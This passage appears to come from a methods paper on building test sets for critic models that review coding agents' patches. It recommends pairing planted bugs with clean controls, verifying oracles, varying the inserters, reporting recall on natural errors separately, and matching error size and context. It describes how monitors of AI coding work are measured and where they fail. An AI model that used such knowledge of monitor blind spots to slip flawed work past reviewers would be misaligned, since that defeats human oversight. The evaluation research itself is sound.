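A good test therefore uses both planted and natural errors. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of models that check coding agents' work, includes a small test set of this kind, with 37 official patches as correct controls, 34 patches from which the researchers removed a necessary piece, and a pilot set of 30 natural cases. The evidence supports five choices for anyone building a larger test set.

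Each faulty piece of work should be paired with a copy without the error, because a critic that objects to everything would otherwise score well. The judge must also be able to record a false alarm on that copy. SecPRBench includes a repaired version of every change, but its judge could credit a finding only if the flaw was still in the code, so the resulting score of zero on repaired versions doesn't measure false alarms. The judge should instead check whether the critic claims that the removed error is present. The critics may have raised false alarms, since Grok 4.6 reported only 4% fewer problems on the repaired versions than on the flawed ones.

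Both the planted errors and the oracle need to be verified. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) calls EvilCoder unsuitable for estimating recall because it plants security flaws without any guarantee that they are real. The patches that Shen and colleagues relabelled show that a test suite used as an oracle can also be wrong.

Using more than one kind of inserter keeps the biases of any one from determining how critics rank. EvilCoder uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to find places to plant flaws, so its flaws share the limits of that analysis and may bias a test of similar tools. Inserters can also produce bugs of very different difficulty in the same files, as Chen and colleagues' did. A ranking that holds for each inserter separately is more believable than one based on their average.

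Researchers should report recall on natural errors separately, because a large planted set would dominate a combined score. If a critic finds 78% of 500 planted errors and 40% of 50 natural ones, its combined recall is still about 75%. Researchers should also sort the natural errors into the same types as the planted ones, to see how much of any gap comes from a different mix of types.

Planted and natural errors should also match in size and context, or a difference in length will look like a difference in naturalness. Qi and colleagues paired 700 planted bugs with 700 historical ones from the same projects, with edits of similar size, then asked two models to tell them apart. They also added obvious signs of editing to some of the planted bugs to check that the models could recognise a fake. When scoring critics, it would be worth matching the number of files involved as well, because recall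 in SecPRBench fell sharply when a flaw's cause was spread over several files. The critic should also have the same tools and access to the project for both kinds of error.
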